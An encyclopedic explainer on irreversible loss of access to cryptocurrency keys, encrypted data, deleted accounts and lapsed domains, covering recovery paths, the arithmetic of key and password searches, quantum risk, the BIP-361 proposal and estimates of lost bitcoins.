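# Irreversible loss of access through destroyed keys, deleted accounts and lapsed domains

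## What does it mean to lose access for good?

Losing access to something means losing the practical ability to use, read or control it while it still exists. For example, money may still be in the ledger, or files on the disk, but their owner cannot get to them. Many such losses last a few minutes, but some are permanent, depending mainly on whether anyone else is able and willing to restore access.

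Someone who forgets the password to Gmail, Google's webmail service, can reset it by passing a series of checks. Google does not limit the number of attempts. If the checks fail, Google suggests opening a new account, and it takes no phone calls from people who cannot sign in. Even then, Google still has the ability to restore access.

Someone who destroys the only copy of a Bitcoin key can't ask anyone to restore access, because no company runs Bitcoin. The computers that keep its ledger accept a payment only if it carries a signature made with the right key, and there is no procedure for considering an owner's explanation. According to the Bitcoin.org guide *Securing your wallet*, even a forgotten wallet password can mean "permanently lost" funds, whereas a bank would have ways to help. The remedy is a backup, which the owner has to make beforehand.

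In both cases the property is still where it was. A Bitcoin wallet holds keys, while the coins are entries on the blockchain, the public ledger. Destroying the wallet leaves the coins on the ledger, but nobody can spend them. Many people believe that the wallet contains the coins, a mistake that O'Reilly's *Chapter 5. Wallet Recovery* attributes to the comparison with wallets for cash.

### Credentials, keys and recovery paths

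A credential is anything a person presents to prove the right to act, such as a password, key, token, device or code. Most credentials work only because another party has agreed to recognise them. For example, Google's computers open a mailbox when the password matches, and Google can reset the password by having them accept a different one.

Cryptographic keys are less forgiving. Many come in pairs. The private key is a secret number that alone can sign transactions or decrypt data for its matching public key. The public key is a number that the holder can give to everybody, and other people use it to check the holder's signatures or to encrypt messages to the holder. Losing one half does not disable the other. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns customers of its key-storage service that after they delete a private key, people with the public key can go on encrypting data with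 it. They get no error message, and nobody can decrypt what they produce. Bitcoin has the same trap, since people can keep sending coins to an address whose private key is gone. (Much stored data relies instead on a single secret key that both encrypts and decrypts. Losing that one is just as bad.)

The provider is the company or body that runs an account, a cloud service or a domain registration, and it may be able to restore access. A recovery path is any series of steps, technical or human, by which a person who has lost a credential can regain access. NIST, the US standards agency, recognises four kinds in its guidelines on online identity: a code that the user saved earlier, a code that the provider sends to a recovery address, a code that it sends to a trusted contact, and a repeat of the original identity check. The identity check helps only people whose identity the provider has already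 checked. NIST requires everyone else to use one of the codes. So a user who never proved their identity or named a contact, and who has lost the saved code and the old phone number, has no recovery path left, even if they can give the provider a convincing explanation.

Recovery methods also differ in what they restore. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State (2026), compares 77 published designs and studies of key recovery. In 38, the person gets back the same secret or an equivalent one. In 16, the old secret stays lost and control moves to a new key, owner or account. Another 16 combine the two, and the rest are forensic methods and general frameworks. A Gmail reset moves control rather than restoring the old secret. The owner of an ordinary Bitcoin key can regain access only by recovering the secret, unless they set up another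 arrangement in advance.

Permanent lockout is the state in which the rightful holder has no way left to recover access. Credentials matter only as far as they provide a way back in. A person who has lost every credential can sometimes regain access within hours, while the correct password is useless if the account no longer exists. It is hard to be sure that a lockout is permanent, because the holder may have overlooked a way to recover access, such as a paper copy of a key in a drawer.

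### What it takes to put things back

A useful test comes from work on AI agents, meaning AI models that act through tools such as a command line or a browser. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, wanted to know which of an agent's actions someone can reverse, and they built a five-level scale on the answer. For exact restoration they set three conditions:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history that the person can reach or in a copy made before the action.
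2. The person already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else stepping in.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An edit to a private document usually passes all three. Deleting a database fails the first if nobody made a copy. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on coordinating several AI agents, explains that the deletion destroys the information needed to undo it.

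When someone loses access, the first condition is usually met but the second is not. The blockchain shows the exact balance, Google has the mail, and the registrar's files show who held the domain, but the person lacks the authority to act on any of it. Waghmare and Sufi remark that an audit log can satisfy the first condition and neither of the others, and somebody locked out is in a similar position. AWS, for instance, writes a log entry when a customer schedules a key for deletion and another when the key is deleted. The entries accurately record the mistake, but the customer cannot reverse it once the key is gone.

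The key was itself part of the earlier state, so one could fairly object that a destroyed key without a backup fails the first condition as well. Wanting the key back is still different from wanting the money back, though, and the record of the money is complete. The objection is weaker for accounts and domains, because no irreplaceable secret is missing and the provider could issue a new credential right away.

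The second condition is also very strict. Even a lockout that a support agent fixes in ten minutes fails it, because the agent had to step in. A lockout that fails this condition is therefore permanent only if nobody else has the authority to restore access and is willing to use it. The third condition tends to fail with time. While the holder is shut out, customers go elsewhere and correspondents get no answer, and regaining control does not undo those losses.

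### Four kinds of loss

Who else has the authority to restore access, and for how long, depends on what the person lost. Providers often impose a waiting period between a deletion request and the final deletion. AWS requires 7 to 30 days for an encryption key, with 30 as the default, and customers can cancel the deletion until the period ends. Google says its deletion process often includes a recovery period of up to a month.

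A domain registry keeps the master list of names for an ending such as .com, and registrars sell and manage the registrations. The *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* of ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, requires most registries for generic endings to hold a deleted name for 30 days. During that time, the registrar that deleted the name can restore it at the former holder's request. Bitcoin has no equivalent, because destroying a key doesn't involve a request to anyone.

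| What the person lost | What still exists | Who could restore access | How long they have | Can a stranger take the holder's place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency key | The coins, as entries on the blockchain | Anyone with a backup of the key or its recovery phrase, and nobody else | No deadline | Only by finding a copy of the key or breaking the cryptography |
| Encryption key (at AWS) | The encrypted data | The customer, by cancelling the deletion; afterwards, for some types of key, a customer who kept the original key material | 7 to 30 days to cancel | Not without a copy of the key: strangers cannot read the data either |
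| Deleted account (at Google) | The stored data, generally for about two months, and for up to six in backups | Google | Often up to a month | Not by re-registering the old username, which Google blocks |
| Domain name (most generic endings) | The name itself | The registrar, at the former holder's request | Until the registrar deletes the expired name, then 30 days | Yes, by registering it after its release |

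The times in the table are only a rough guide. ICANN lets registrars delete a domain name at any point after it expires, so the 30 days may begin almost immediately or weeks later. Google doesn't promise users a definite recovery period, and someone who deleted an account "a while ago" may no longer be able to recover it. Google also reserves the right to delete accounts after two years of inactivity, so the waiting period can begin without a request from the holder.

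### Theft, deleted data and outages

People use "lost" for several problems that need different responses. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues found the same confusion in the research literature. They distinguished loss, where the rightful party has no usable access, from theft, where someone else may have the key.

When a thief copies a private key, the owner can at first still use their own copy, and can move the coins to safety if they notice in time. Once the thief has moved the coins, the owner's key still works but controls an empty address. The obvious precautions against loss and theft conflict, because each extra copy of a key protects against loss but is one more thing to steal. NIST gives priority to preventing theft. It tells providers to assume in general that a lost device is in the wrong hands, and to cancel compromised credentials promptly, on the ground that leaving one active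 usually does more harm than cancelling a good one by mistake. That rule is sensible, though it means some legitimate users will be locked out.

Deleting data is different from losing access to it, because no credential can recover data that no longer exists. Deleting a Google account causes both losses. The user is locked out immediately, and the data is destroyed a few weeks later.

An outage ends when whatever failed comes back, but until then it can look just like the early stage of a permanent loss. An AWS key can't decrypt anything while it is disabled or awaiting deletion. An administrator can re-enable a disabled key a year later, but a pending deletion has to be cancelled before the waiting period ends. A team that mistakes a pending deletion for an outage and waits for it to clear will lose the key. People can also mistake a temporary failure for a permanent loss. Google notes that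 changes to recovery details can take up to seven days to take effect, so a recovery attempt that fails on Monday may succeed the following week.

### Transfer, policy and mathematics

A loss can become final because someone else now holds what was lost, as usually happens with a lapsed domain. The *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* of Hostinger, a company that sells domain names, describes several stages that an expired name passes through before its release to the general public. After that, someone else may have bought it in good faith. A registry could still technically change its records, but returning the name would mean taking it from the new holder. The new holder can also receive email sent to the old addresses, including password resets for other accounts, so the previous owner can lose those accounts too.

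Identifier reuse means giving a freed name, address or number to a new holder, and a provider can refuse to do it. Google doesn't allow it for Gmail, so nobody, including the former holder, can open a new account under a deleted username. Retiring an address seems clearly better than giving it to a stranger, at least for a former holder whose bank still sends email to it.

Finality by policy means that the provider could restore access but will not. Google's backups may hold a deleted user's data for up to six months, but the usual recovery period is at most a month. After that period, the data may still exist, but the user has no promised way to get them back. Such refusals are frustrating but not always arbitrary, because a provider that reopens accounts for anyone with a plausible story will also reopen them for thieves. Policy is the only one of the three obstacles that a provider can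 remove by changing its mind, and only while there is something left to restore.

When the only key to encrypted data is gone, nobody can restore access, even if everyone involved agrees to it. Once AWS has deleted the only copy of a customer's key, it cannot read the customer's data, even though it owns the machines and employs the engineers. The same can be true of accounts on end-to-end encrypted services, where users hold the keys and the provider stores only encrypted data. *SoK* (2024), a survey of web authentication, describes provider-assisted recovery in such services as inherently impossible. It also cites research in which users of an encrypted email service named the provider as someone they might turn to after losing their recovery code. The provider may be able to give back the address, but the old mail would stay unreadable. Forgetting a password can therefore have very different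 consequences for two webmail accounts that look identical on the screen.

"Nobody can" means that nobody currently knows a feasible way to compute the missing key with existing machines. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and named no algorithm. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), they also did not say whether the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures is affected. Quantum computers are an older worry. According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a future quantum computer would threaten only the bitcoins whose public keys are visible on the blockchain, some 6 to 7 million by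 recent counts. These developments offer little help to someone who has destroyed a key, because anybody with a method for recovering private keys from public ones could use it, and the rightful owner would have no head start.

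## Why can a lost key not be recomputed, and when does a "lost" one come back?

A private key is a number, and there are far too many possible numbers for anyone to find a lost key in practice by trying them all. Most modern Bitcoin wallets compute their keys from a recovery phrase, a list of usually 12 or 24 ordinary words that the owner copies onto paper. Each word comes from a standard list of 2,048, or 2^11, so it carries 11 bits, and 12 words carry 132. The wallet software picks 128 of those bits at random and calculates the other four from them as a checksum, which it uses to detect most copying mistakes.

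That leaves 2^128 valid phrases, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tested a trillion of them every second would need roughly 10^19 years to try them all. The universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. On average the search would succeed halfway through, but even a billion such machines would need up to ten billion years. A trillion per second is also a very generous assumption, since wallet software has to put each phrase through 2,048 rounds of calculation before it gets a key to test.

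### Missing words

Someone who still has most of the phrase has a much better chance of recovering it. Suppose 11 of the 12 words survive and the owner knows the position of the missing one. There are only 2,048 candidates for that word, and about 128 of them pass the checksum, since one in 16 does so by chance. Recovery software derives addresses from each of these and looks for one that the owner recognises or that holds coins on the blockchain.

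The table assumes a 12-word phrase and a slow machine that fully tests 1,000 phrases a second. The times count only phrases that pass the checksum, because rejecting the others is quick.

| What the owner has lost | Phrases to try | Phrases that pass the checksum | Time for a full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word, position known | 2,048 | about 128 | under a second |
| One word, position unknown | about 24,600 | about 1,500 | 2 seconds |
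| Two words, positions known | about 4.2 million | about 262,000 | 4 minutes |
| The order of all 12 words | about 479 million | about 30 million | 8 hours |
| Three words, positions known | about 8.6 billion | about 537 million | 6 days |
| Four words, positions known | about 17.6 trillion | about 1.1 trillion | 35 years |
| Everything | about 5.4 × 10^39 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^28 years |

Each additional missing word multiplies the work by 2,048. With a thousand times the computing power, four missing words would take about two weeks and five would take about 70 years. Thieves can run the same search, so a photograph that shows ten of the 12 words is almost as useful to them as the whole phrase.

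### Forgotten passwords

Many wallets also use a password to encrypt the file that holds the private keys, so a person who still has the file only needs to guess the password. An eight-character password drawn at random from the 95 printable characters on a keyboard has about 6.6 × 10^15 possibilities, or 53 bits. A machine making a trillion guesses a second would try them all in under two hours.

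People rarely choose passwords at random. They take a name, a date or a favourite phrase and add some punctuation, and years later they may still remember part of it. A search that starts from those habits can skip most of the possibilities. Someone who says they have "lost" their bitcoins therefore has a realistic chance of recovering them if they still have the encrypted file and vaguely remember the password, but no chance if they have destroyed the file and every backup.

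### The wallet that Claude helped to open

In May 2026 a man who posts on X as @cprkrn regained access to 5 bitcoins after about 11 years, with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to Gizmodo, he bought them in 2015 for about $250 each and kept them in a Blockchain.com wallet. Soon afterwards he changed the password while stoned and forgot the new one, remembering only two of its three parts. He ran btcrecover, an open-source recovery tool, on rented processors and tried about 3.5 trillion combinations for around $15, but none worked.

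A few weeks before the breakthrough he found an old phrase in a college notebook, but it did not open the current wallet file. He then gave Claude the entire contents of his college computer. Claude found an older backup of the wallet file, which the phrase did open. When someone changes a wallet password, the software encrypts the same keys again under the new password, but earlier copies of the file still open with the old one.

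Nobody guessed the forgotten password or broke any cryptography. His own post said that Claude had "cracked" the wallet, which is wrong, as both Gizmodo and Android Authority's *Claude helps recover $400,000 in Bitcoin after a very expensive stoner mistake* (2026) point out. The post drew more than 14 million views, according to HotHardware's *Claude AI Helps Trader Recover $400,000 in Bitcoin Trapped Since 2015*.

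The press accounts disagree about much of the rest:

- **The guesses.** Gizmodo attributes the 3.5 trillion attempts to the man himself. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin trader recovers $400,000 using Claude AI after getting 'stoned'* credits them to Claude. HotHardware has about 7 trillion, a figure that the man gave as a joke.
- **The password.** Gizmodo prints a string of characters as the password he forgot. HotHardware prints the same string as his original recovery phrase, which it plainly isn't, since recovery phrases consist of words from the standard list.
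- **The backup.** Gizmodo and Tom's Hardware both date the file to December 2019. Tom's Hardware also places it before the password change, which happened years earlier. The date may be that of a later copy, but neither outlet explains it.

Nearly all of this comes from the man's own posts and screenshots, but blockchain records show that 5 bitcoins, then worth just under $400,000, left a long-dormant wallet that week. They can't show how he obtained the key.

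According to Tom's Hardware, Claude found that btcrecover had not been combining the passwords properly with another value that the wallet needed. If so, at least some of the earlier guesses would have failed even if they were correct. A failed search is weak evidence that a password is unrecoverable unless somebody has first tested the tool on a wallet with a known password.

Wallet-recovery experts quoted by HotHardware described Claude's part as "more of a forensics sorting". That seems fair, but the sorting is still valuable because many people have old laptops and notebooks they have never searched properly. Giving all that material to an online service is a security risk, and the man sensibly moved his coins to a new wallet at once.

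### Weak random numbers

The figure of 10^19 years applies only if the software chose at random, and some software didn't. In 2013 a man in Europe, known publicly only as Michael, used the password manager RoboForm to generate a 20-character password for a wallet with 43.6 bitcoins. He kept the password in an encrypted file, which later became corrupted. Twenty random letters and digits allow about 7 × 10^35 combinations, so guessing looked hopeless.

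Joe Grand, a hardware engineer, and his colleague Bruno reverse-engineered the old version of RoboForm and found that the passwords it generated depended on the computer's clock. Anyone who set the clock to the same second and picked the same settings would get the same password. Michael did not know the exact date, but the three months from March to May 2013 contain fewer than 8 million seconds. After some wrong guesses about the dates and settings, they found the password, which RoboForm had generated on 15 May 2013. Grand announced the recovery in May 2024. RoboForm's maker had changed the generator in 2015, so the method works only on older passwords.

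The same kind of flaw can let a thief take coins. In July 2023, thieves emptied wallets whose recovery phrases came from a program called Libbitcoin Explorer. Its generator used only 32 bits of randomness, so it could produce only about 4.3 billion different phrases of a given length. A gaming PC can try that many in days, so the wallets were vulnerable even though their owners had kept the phrases secret.

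### Devices that limit attempts

Guessing trillions of passwords requires a copy of the encrypted data and a computer that can try them without interruption. Some devices prevent this. Stefan Thomas, a programmer in San Francisco, kept the keys to 7,002 bitcoins on an IronKey, an encrypted USB drive, and lost the paper on which he had written the password. The drive permanently locks its contents after ten wrong attempts, and by January 2021 he had made eight. At about $79,000 a coin, Gizmodo's figure for May 2026, the bitcoins would be worth about $550 million.

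With a limit of ten guesses, even a mediocre password is very hard to guess, for thieves and forgetful owners alike. Getting past the limit means attacking the hardware. In October 2023 the recovery firm Unciphered announced that it could do this on that type of IronKey, and it offered to help Thomas. He declined, having already arranged for two other teams to try. In 2022 Grand had recovered the PIN of a Trezor One, a small device for storing cryptocurrency keys, by disturbing its power supply at the right moment and reading its memory. Such a flaw can help an owner who has forgotten a PIN, but it can also help a thief who has stolen the device.

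### From public key to private key

All these recoveries depended on something the owner still had, such as a file, a device or a rough date. Someone with none of these may still have the public key, which is often visible on the blockchain. Wallet software computes the public key from the private key, so recovering the private key from it would mean running that calculation backwards.

Bitcoin uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Everyone starts from the same published point, G. If the private key is the number k, the public key is the point kG, the sum of k copies of G. Since k can be 77 digits long, the software doubles points and adds the results instead of adding the copies one at a time. To reach 100G, for example, it doubles six times (2G, 4G, 8G, 16G, 32G, 64G) and then adds 64G, 32G and 4G, which takes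 eight steps instead of 99. A real key takes about 500 steps at most.

No such shortcut is known for going backwards. The points jump around the curve in no apparent order, so a wrong guess doesn't reveal whether the right number is higher or lower. The best published methods for ordinary computers need about as many steps as the square root of the number of keys. There are roughly 2^256 keys, so these methods take about 2^128 steps, about the same as searching every 12-word phrase. Nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible.

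The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 may include a faster way to recompute a lost key. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods, so outsiders have had to draw inferences from official advice. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are likely broken or significantly weaker than cryptographers thought. He named the widely used curves P-256 and Curve25519; Bitcoin uses a different curve of the same size, secp256k1. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that a source also told the security expert Bruce Schneier that P-256 was broken, though Schneier warned that cryptographers use "broken" in a special sense.

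If a new method cut the work from 2^128 steps to 2^100, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the trillion-a-second machine would still need about 40 billion years per key. At 2^80 steps it would need about 38,000 years, and an attacker with 38,000 such machines could recover a key in about one year. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) acknowledges that no public paper gives the actual number of steps.

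The official statements don't settle the matter for Bitcoin. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other government offices judged on 2 December that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told operators of classified systems to remove several encryption methods, including some that cryptocurrencies use. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the agency did not say those methods were broken, and that it does not currently approve any of them for such systems anyway.

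### What a quantum computer would change

A large quantum computer could find k much faster using Shor's algorithm, which the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. The algorithm turns the search for k into a search for a repeating pattern, which quantum computers can find efficiently. The work then grows only moderately as keys get longer. No existing machine is large or reliable enough to recover a Bitcoin key this way.

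The attacker would also need to see the public key. Many Bitcoin addresses contain only a hash of it, the output of a calculation that nobody knows how to reverse. The public key first appears on the blockchain when the owner spends from the address, and any coins left there or sent there later are exposed. Some of the oldest coins are exposed even though they have never moved, because the early pay-to-public-key (P2PK) format puts the full public key on the blockchain from the start.

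*Bitcoin Quantum Risk* (Jones, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Glassnode counted 7.12 million exposed bitcoins on 10 November 2026, or 35.4% of all those issued. In May its count was 6.04 million, or 30.2%. The increase comes from where people keep their coins, not from progress in quantum computing. Coins at reused addresses make up 25.8% of the supply, and their owners can end this exposure by moving them to a fresh address. Nearly 10% of the supply, about 1.9 million coins, is exposed for other reasons, mainly the type of address. About 1.1 million P2PK coins probably belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Developers Target End of January 2027 for Quantum-Resistant Proposals* (2026).

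Nobody knows how many of the exposed coins are lost. Only someone with the machine could spend those lost coins again. Lost coins protected by a hash would remain unspendable if their public key had never appeared.

### The plan to restrict old signatures

Coins can move to safer addresses only if someone with the key moves them. Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues (2026), in *Post Quantum Migration and Legacy Signature Sunset*, propose what to do about the rest. Their draft, known as BIP-361 (for Bitcoin Improvement Proposal), assumes that Bitcoin has already adopted a signature scheme that resists quantum computers. It would then tighten the rules in two phases:

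1. **Phase A** would begin 160,000 blocks, or about three years, after activation. Nobody could send coins to the old, vulnerable types of address any more. Owners could still spend from them, as long as the coins went to a new type.
2. **Phase B** would begin two years later. An ordinary signature would no longer be enough to spend the old coins. The owner would also have to pass a "rescue protocol", a test designed so that a quantum attacker would fail it.

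The test has to rely on something the owner knows and the attacker can't compute. Most wallets built since 2012 derive their keys from a single seed through a chain of hashes. A quantum computer could work out a private key from its public key, but it couldn't reverse the hashes to find the parent key. An owner with the seed could prove they know the parent key without revealing it.

This is milder than the original plan. The first version, Lopp's *A Post Quantum Migration Proposal* (2025), told holders they would "certainly lose access" to their funds if they failed to upgrade. In the current text, Lopp and colleagues warn of "additional friction". They admit that they don't yet know how much of the old supply a rescue protocol could cover. They know of none for P2PK coins, where the owner has no knowledge that a quantum attacker would lack. For those coins they support Hourglass, a separate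 proposal to limit how quickly anyone could spend them. This is hard to reconcile with their objection, in the same document, to schemes that let attackers take coins at a controlled rate.

Some owners would therefore have a valid private key and still be unable to spend. A person who saved one key from a 2011 wallet has no seed to prove knowledge of. The man in the May 2026 case might have had the same problem because, according to Tom's Hardware, his coins depended on keys stored separately in the wallet file, which the recovery phrase could not regenerate. If he had found the file after Phase B, he would have needed another kind of proof. Such a proof might exist if his public key had never appeared on the blockchain, because then he would know it and an attacker would not.

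### Theft or confiscation?

Supporters of restrictions see them as a defence against large-scale theft. Lopp (2025), in *Against Allowing Quantum Recovery of Bitcoin*, argues that letting quantum computers take the coins would transfer wealth from people who hadn't heard of the danger to the few organisations that could afford such a machine. The new holders would probably sell, which would hurt everyone else who owns bitcoins. He quotes the developer Pieter Wuille, who wrote of such a situation, "I cannot see how the currency can maintain any value at all". Lopp also expects a deadline to make procrastinators move their coins.

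Critics call it confiscation. They argue that people bought bitcoins on the understanding that a valid key would always be enough to spend them, and that nobody should have to follow the news to keep their money. Hunter Beast, another developer whom Lopp quotes, would rather "let those with quantum computers free up old coins" and accept a temporary effect on the price. Critics also worry that if Bitcoin's users can agree to block quantum theft, somebody will ask them to reverse an ordinary theft next. Lopp replies that a neutral rule would cover every address of a vulnerable type without singling anyone out. He prefers the word "burning" to "confiscation" because no one would receive the coins.

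Lopp's argument is the stronger one for coins that really are lost. Their owners can't spend them whether or not they are frozen, and he suspects that James Howells, who threw away a hard drive with the key to 8,000 bitcoins, would rather see them frozen than taken by a stranger. A freeze would still make any backup found later useless, unless the rescue protocol covered it. The argument is weaker for people who have their keys but miss the deadline. They would probably have lost the coins anyway if a quantum attacker came, but if none ever does, the new rules will have locked them out needlessly.

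The blockchain doesn't show whether an owner has lost the key or just hasn't moved the coins. On 3 December 2026, someone moved 1,350 bitcoins that miners had earned before 2011, according to EconoTimes. Until then, an observer could easily have counted them as lost.

A freeze without a workable rescue would make coins permanently unspendable, as destroying their keys would, unless Bitcoin's users repealed the rule that froze them. Repeal is possible in theory but would be hard, because old software can keep running when the rules are tightened, whereas practically everyone would have to upgrade to loosen them again.

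### Where developers stand in December 2026

None of this is close to taking effect, because BIP-361 is still a draft and depends on a signature scheme that Bitcoin doesn't yet have. On 3 December 2026 nine developers, including Wuille, announced in *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (Poinsot, Fields, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) that post-quantum signatures were now their top priority. They plan to publish draft proposals for a signature scheme and at least one new type of address by the end of January 2027. They cited the US government's announcement of the day before as a reason to hurry, but said they knew of no concrete attack and had no inside information. They signed as individuals, and adoption will depend on Bitcoin's users.

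Their plan leaves open what should happen to coins that nobody moves. Timing is a problem for BIP-361 in any case. Lopp and colleagues cite an estimate that a quantum computer able to break Bitcoin's signatures could arrive as early as 2027 to 2030. Even if the new signatures and BIP-361 both took effect in February 2027, Phase B would not begin until early 2032. That schedule is very optimistic, because Bitcoin's rule changes often take years.

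## How much cryptocurrency is out of reach, and how can anyone tell?

Nobody knows how many bitcoins are out of reach. Published estimates run from about 3,000 to almost 4 million, largely because the people who made them counted different things. The blockchain shows when each coin last moved, but not why it hasn't moved since. The owner may have lost the key, died without leaving instructions, or decided to wait for a higher price. If someone loses a key the day after a transaction, those coins will be indistinguishable for years from coins that someone is saving.

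Every estimate needs a rule for deciding which unmoved coins to count as lost. A strict rule misses most of the lost coins, while a loose one includes many that their owners can still access but have chosen not to move.

### Addresses without a key

The strictest way to count lost cryptocurrency is to include only coins at burn addresses, which are not made from a private key. An ordinary address contains the hash of a public key and ends with a checksum. Someone can make a burn address by writing a readable phrase in place of the hash and adding a valid checksum. The network accepts payments to that address, but nobody has a key for it. One such address begins "1HeyYouGetBackToWorkNow".

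El Khatib and Legout (2025), in *Bitcoin Burn Addresses*, looked for burn addresses among the 1.28 billion addresses on the blockchain up to April 2024. They sorted about 209,000 suspiciously repetitive addresses by hand, trained a small neural network on the results, ran it on the 43 million addresses that had never sent coins, and checked every candidate by eye. They found 7,905 burn addresses holding 3,197.61 bitcoins, or 0.016% of the supply.

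An address containing a readable word may still be spendable, because some people generate keys until one produces an address containing their name. In the older address format, each extra character multiplies the work by 58. At a million tries a second, 11 chosen characters would take about 792,000 years, so El Khatib and Legout required at least 11 for an address to count as unspendable (and 13 in the newer format, which uses a smaller alphabet). They admit that the usual term, "provably unspendable", is technically an overstatement. There are far more possible keys than older-format addresses, so some key almost certainly fits each one, though finding it would take around 2^160 attempts.

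The total is a minimum because neither the model nor a person can recognize a burn address that looks random. The model found only 16 of the 100 addresses that someone used to store one animated image. The total also leaves out coins that became unspendable through malformed transactions.

We can learn very little about carelessness from this figure, though. More than 99% of the coins are at three addresses, and the addresses that received the most belong to schemes in which people destroyed bitcoins on purpose, for instance to obtain a new token. The other 7,902 addresses hold fewer than 32 bitcoins between them. The figure leaves out almost everyone who lost a password or threw away a laptop, because their addresses are ordinary.

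### Estimates based on age

To include those people, analysts have to guess which coins are lost by how long they have sat unmoved. The best-known attempt came from Chainalysis, a company that studies the blockchain for clients such as the US tax authority. *Nearly 4 Million Bitcoins Lost Forever, New Study Says* (Roberts and Rapp, 2017) reported the company's estimate that between 2.78 and 3.79 million bitcoins were lost, or 17% to 23% of those then in existence.

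Chainalysis divided the supply by age and gave each group its own loss rate. It assumed that none of the coins mined in 2017 were lost. It counted 2% of the coins that had moved within the past year as lost, based on reports of losses it collected from the internet. Most of the uncertainty was about coins that had not moved for two to seven years, and the low estimate assumed that 30% of these were lost.

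Chainalysis identified lost coins partly by checking which old wallets became active after August 2017, when some users split off a new currency, Bitcoin Cash, and everyone who held bitcoins received the same number of the new coins. The split gave people who had ignored their wallets for years a reason to use their keys. But an owner who distrusted the new currency or never heard about it would still look like someone who had lost the key. Chainalysis kept most of its method confidential, so outsiders can't check how it dealt with this.

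By 2024 Chainalysis was publishing a simpler figure, which counted as "lost" the roughly 1.8 million bitcoins that had not moved since 2014. In *Old Bitcoin wallets keep waking up*, Roberts (2024) pointed out that hundreds of thousands of coins in the same category had moved in the previous few years. In one typical week in March 2024, 172 of the old wallets became active. Roberts suggested that the total might eventually settle at around 1.5 million.

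The 2024 count sets an upper limit on how many coins that last moved before 2014 are lost, since any that are lost have not moved since and must still be in it. Adding the roughly 1.1 million coins attributed to Bitcoin's creator, which Chainalysis left out, raises that limit to about 2.9 million. The high estimate from 2017 can be right only if people had also lost some 900,000 coins that last moved in 2014 or later. That seems like a lot, given that a bitcoin was by then worth hundreds of dollars.

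*Navigating Bitcoin Storage*, published by the financial company River in 2025, gives a lower estimate of 1.57 million bitcoins permanently lost, 98% of them before 2020. River counted as lost some of the coins that had not moved since a certain date, but the text doesn't give the date or the method for choosing those coins.

People probably look after their keys better now that bitcoins are valuable, as Roberts and Rapp expected, but the 98% figure is weak evidence of this. A method that looks for long-unmoved coins can hardly detect a key lost last year, so it would show few recent losses even if people were as careless as ever. River's headline figure of more than 3 million bitcoins also includes thefts from exchanges and exchange bankruptcies, so it shouldn't be used in a comparison of lost keys.

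### The creator's coins

The largest single judgement in any of these estimates is whether to count the coins of Satoshi Nakamoto, who has been silent since 2011, as lost. Researchers attribute these coins to Nakamoto based on patterns in the earliest mined blocks, and nobody knows whether the keys still exist. The owner may be dead, may have deliberately destroyed the keys, or may be alive and unwilling to attract attention.

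In 2017 Chainalysis assumed that about 1 million of these coins were permanently lost. Excluding them lowers its range to roughly 1.8 to 2.8 million. River doesn't specify in its text whether its estimate of 1.57 million includes them. If it does, everyone else has lost fewer than 500,000 bitcoins. If it doesn't, everyone else has lost the full 1.57 million, and the combined total could be nearly 2.7 million.

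James Check and David Puell's 2023 estimate has the same problem. *2011년 이전 비트코인 2,300개 이동…실현손실 7일 평균 28억 달러 사상 최대* (채, 2026) reports that they presumed 1.457 million bitcoins that had not moved since July 2010 were lost. Most of Nakamoto's coins date from before then, so they probably make up most of that total.

| Estimate | What it counts | Bitcoins | Creator's coins | Main likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
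| El Khatib and Legout, 2025 | Coins at recognisable burn addresses | 3,197.61 | Left out | Far too low as a measure of lost keys |
| Chainalysis, 2017 | A share of each age group | 2.78 to 3.79 million | Included, about 1 million | Probably too high at the upper end |
| Chainalysis, 2024 | All coins unmoved since 2014 | 1.8 million | Left out | Includes patient owners, misses later losses |
| Check and Puell, 2023 | Coins unmoved since July 2010 | 1.457 million | Probably included | Misses all later losses |
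| River, 2025 | Part of the long-unmoved coins | 1.57 million | Not stated | Misses recent losses |

Most of this evidence fits a total of 1.5 to 3 million inaccessible coins, including the creator's. This is an estimate rather than a measurement, and much of the range depends on the creator, whose intentions nobody knows.

### Old coins that moved in December 2026

In early December 2026, some of the oldest bitcoins provided a test of whether dormant coins are lost. The day after the US government's advice on encryption, owners of coins with exposed public keys had an unusually good reason to move them. CoinLab's *Satoshi-era bitcoin moves hit at least 2,350 BTC in a day* (2026) cites the tracking service Whale Alert for that total, all from addresses dormant since 2009 or 2010. Chainalysis counted 27 transactions that moved the 1,350 bitcoins of early mining rewards, each transferring 50,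 the reward for a block at the time. These coins went to a type of address that hides the spending conditions behind a hash.

The first reports said about 2,300 bitcoins were moved. By 7 December the total had reached 18,450, according to CoinLab's *Early bitcoin miner moves 18,450 BTC ($879M), then pauses* (2026), after which the transfers stopped. Analysts think one early miner was improving the coins' security, though the records don't prove that the coins all have the same owner.

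Dormant coins are not necessarily lost, even after 16 years without moving. Many others had already moved after long dormancy. Basis Desk's *Dormant Bitcoin Wallets Move $14.7B Since 2018* (2026), an AI-generated news article, reports that 245,000 coins have moved since 2018 after more than six years of inactivity. But December's transfers hardly change the totals, because 18,450 is only about 1% of the 1.8 million coins that Chainalysis listed in 2024.

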